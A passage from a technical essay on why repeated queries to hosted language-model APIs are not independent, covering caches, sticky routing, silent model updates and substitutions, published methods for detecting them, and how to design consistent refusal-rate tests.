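Caches create another link between runs. A prefix cache keeps intermediate results for text the server has already processed, so later requests that begin with the same text can reuse them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names this cache, along with changing batches, as a reason why greedy decoding varies in the serving software SGLang. Thinking Machines explains how this can happen. A program that adds up numbers in blocks of 32 needs four blocks for 128 tokens. If 80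 of those tokens are in the cache and the program handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounding.

A semantic cache returns a stored reply when a new request resembles an old one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) mention in *Model Equality Testing* that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed using semantic caching. If such a cache answers all of a tester's requests, 1,000 replies may be copies of a single draw. A model that says "yes" half the time would then look perfectly consistent, even across paraphrases.

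Successive requests may also go to the same faulty server. In August 2025, an error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Another bug returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

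Sticky routing, which keeps each session on one server, can make a sample less informative. Suppose that a faulty server raises the probability of refusal from 0.3 to 0.6 and that each session has a 16 per cent chance of reaching a faulty server. If a tester sends 1,000 requests in ten sessions of 100, the standard error of the observed refusal rate is 0.038, compared with 0.015 for independent requests, so the 1,000 replies are about as informative as 160 independent ones.

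Part of the guarantee holds despite such dependence. If the tester sends a fixed number of requests one at a time, a version of Hoeffding's inequality that Azuma published in 1967 still applies. It bounds the difference between the observed frequency and the average of the probabilities at each request, given everything that happened before that request. The bound is the same size as for independent runs. However, this average reflects the servers and times sampled in the test, and other users may encounter different ones.

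### Updates and substitutions

Providers typically offer version-pinned endpoints, whose names indicate a particular version of a model. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify that the version stays the same. The system instructions given to a model can also change, as they did for users of Grok on X in three incidents in 2025. A provider can also retire a model and redirect its name to a different one. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

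Gao and colleagues test whether two sources of replies have the same distribution. The sources can be an API and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API at two different times. For two replies to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 · average k between them.

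A permutation test can supply the p-value. If k were 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the statistic would estimate Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², the sum that detects differences Rauba and colleagues' test misses. But long replies almost never repeat, so the position-by-position count works better with small samples.

The count also misses differences in how tokens are combined, because the statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" with equal probability. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the test can't distinguish them.

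In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect alterations to the model. The alterations were watermarks, which change word choices to make text traceable, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The test had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

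Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Llama models from nine providers in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions as legitimate and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known models. Two models from one service, sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed from the official versions on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't guarantee that a service faithfully serves the model it advertises.

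### Cheaper monitoring

Gao and colleagues' test is expensive to repeat every hour. Chauvin and colleagues instead send the single letter "x", request one token, and read the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests with a permutation test. It works only with APIs that return log probabilities, as 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did.

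*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT, a method that uses only the first token of each reply. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token appears every time. To find border inputs, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose first token varies.

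The table shows the cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, whole replies | $146 | 0.67 |
| B3IT, first tokens | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

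The B3IT score comes from a different set of models and changes, so the last two rows don't show which method is better.

B3IT keeps its cost low by using only three new replies for each of five prompts. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time, so raising an alarm whenever one token is missing would cause far too many false alarms. The method instead averages over the prompts, and a shift counted as a change only if it lasted at least four days. The researchers found changes at eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days.

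Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. This is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 2.4 in the B3IT study, which used other endpoints and criteria. At these rates, an endpoint has a 7 to 18 per cent chance of changing during a 30-day test. The monitoring detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, but their combined observation time was only 6.9 years, so the rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year at 95 per cent confidence. The alarm threshold of 12 standard deviations was a practical choice and has no proven error rate.

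A provider can make a substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test prompts, or that mix the substitute's replies with the advertised model's. If one reply in ten comes from the substitute, Gao and colleagues' distance falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, so detecting the substitution takes roughly 100 times as many replies.

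An audit for substitution may also miss changes that matter for consistency. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that flags 78 per cent of substitutions but only 8 per cent of small temperature changes. This selectivity is useful for catching fraud, but a temperature change can reverse a verdict about two prompts even when the model stays the same. The audit also flagged 61 per cent of honest changes in reasoning effort.

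### A false inconsistency

Suppose a model refuses two paraphrases of a request equally often, and an update makes it more cautious:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Prompt B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A tester sends prompt A 1,000 times on Monday, the provider updates the model on Tuesday, and the tester sends prompt B 1,000 times on Wednesday. The observed refusal rates are about 0.20 and 0.30. The gap is more than five standard errors, so almost any test will indicate an inconsistency, even though the model had the same refusal rate for both prompts on each day. Sampling more replies on the same days would increase the statistical significance of this false result.

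An update can also hide a real gap. If the refusal probabilities for A and B are 0.20 and 0.30 before the update and 0.10 and 0.20 after it, sampling A before the update and B after it compares 0.20 with 0.20.

### Designing the test

The simplest protection is to send the prompts in pairs, one A and one B close together, and to choose the order within each pair at random. An update halfway through then affects both prompts almost equally. In the first example, both observed rates would be about 0.25. The random order prevents one prompt from always benefiting from a cache that the other has just filled. Neither pairing nor random ordering makes the replies independent or stops a semantic cache from giving both prompts the same stored reply.

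The betting test from fairness auditing suits such pairs. Let X be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and multiply the gambler's wealth after each pair by

1 + λ · (X_A − X_B − τ),

with λ small enough to keep the factor positive. If A's refusal probability never exceeds B's by more than τ, the expected factor is at most 1 for every pair, whatever happened before. The wealth therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 5 per cent, even if the provider updates the model during the test or successive pairs are related. The two requests in a pair still have to meet the same conditions.

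Certifying closeness is harder when the model can change. If the gambler instead bets against the claim that the gap is always at least τ, winning shows only that the gap was below τ at some point. An average over the whole test can also mislead, because gaps of 0.10 before an update and −0.10 after it can average to 0. The tester can divide the test into blocks, such as days, and estimate the gap in each. But each block needs enough replies for its own verdict, so ten blocks with the same precision require at least ten times as many replies as one.

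Testers should also record the model name, the date and time, the temperature and other sampling settings, the full prompt, and any version information in the reply. This record lets others repeat the test and may explain a sudden shift, but it will lack anything the provider doesn't disclose. Of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues tested, only two disclosed optimisations that alter the distribution.

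A control prompt can help detect changes during the test. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM, a 1954 method that works like an SPRT but restarts whenever the evidence favours "no change". Suppose the refusal rate for the control prompt is 0.2 and the tester wants to detect a rise to 0.3. Each refusal multiplies the running score by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and each other reply multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, but the score never falls below 1. If the alarm is set at a score of 1,000, false alarms occur on average at most once per 1,000 independent replies, and the method detects the rise after a little over 200 replies on average. It will miss an update that affects the tested prompts but not the control. A very sensitive control, such as a border input, raises alarms for changes that may be irrelevant to the test.

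If a model's weights are public, the tester can run it locally, which keeps the version, temperature and software fixed. Batch-invariant programs also remove the effect of load. Each run still needs its own random seed, or the sample will consist of copies. Testers can't run a model locally if its weights are secret, and many lack the hardware for the largest open models.

A result from testing a local copy of a language model applies only to that copy. To transfer it to a hosted version, the tester has to bound the distance between the two, as with any verified model and the running system it describes.
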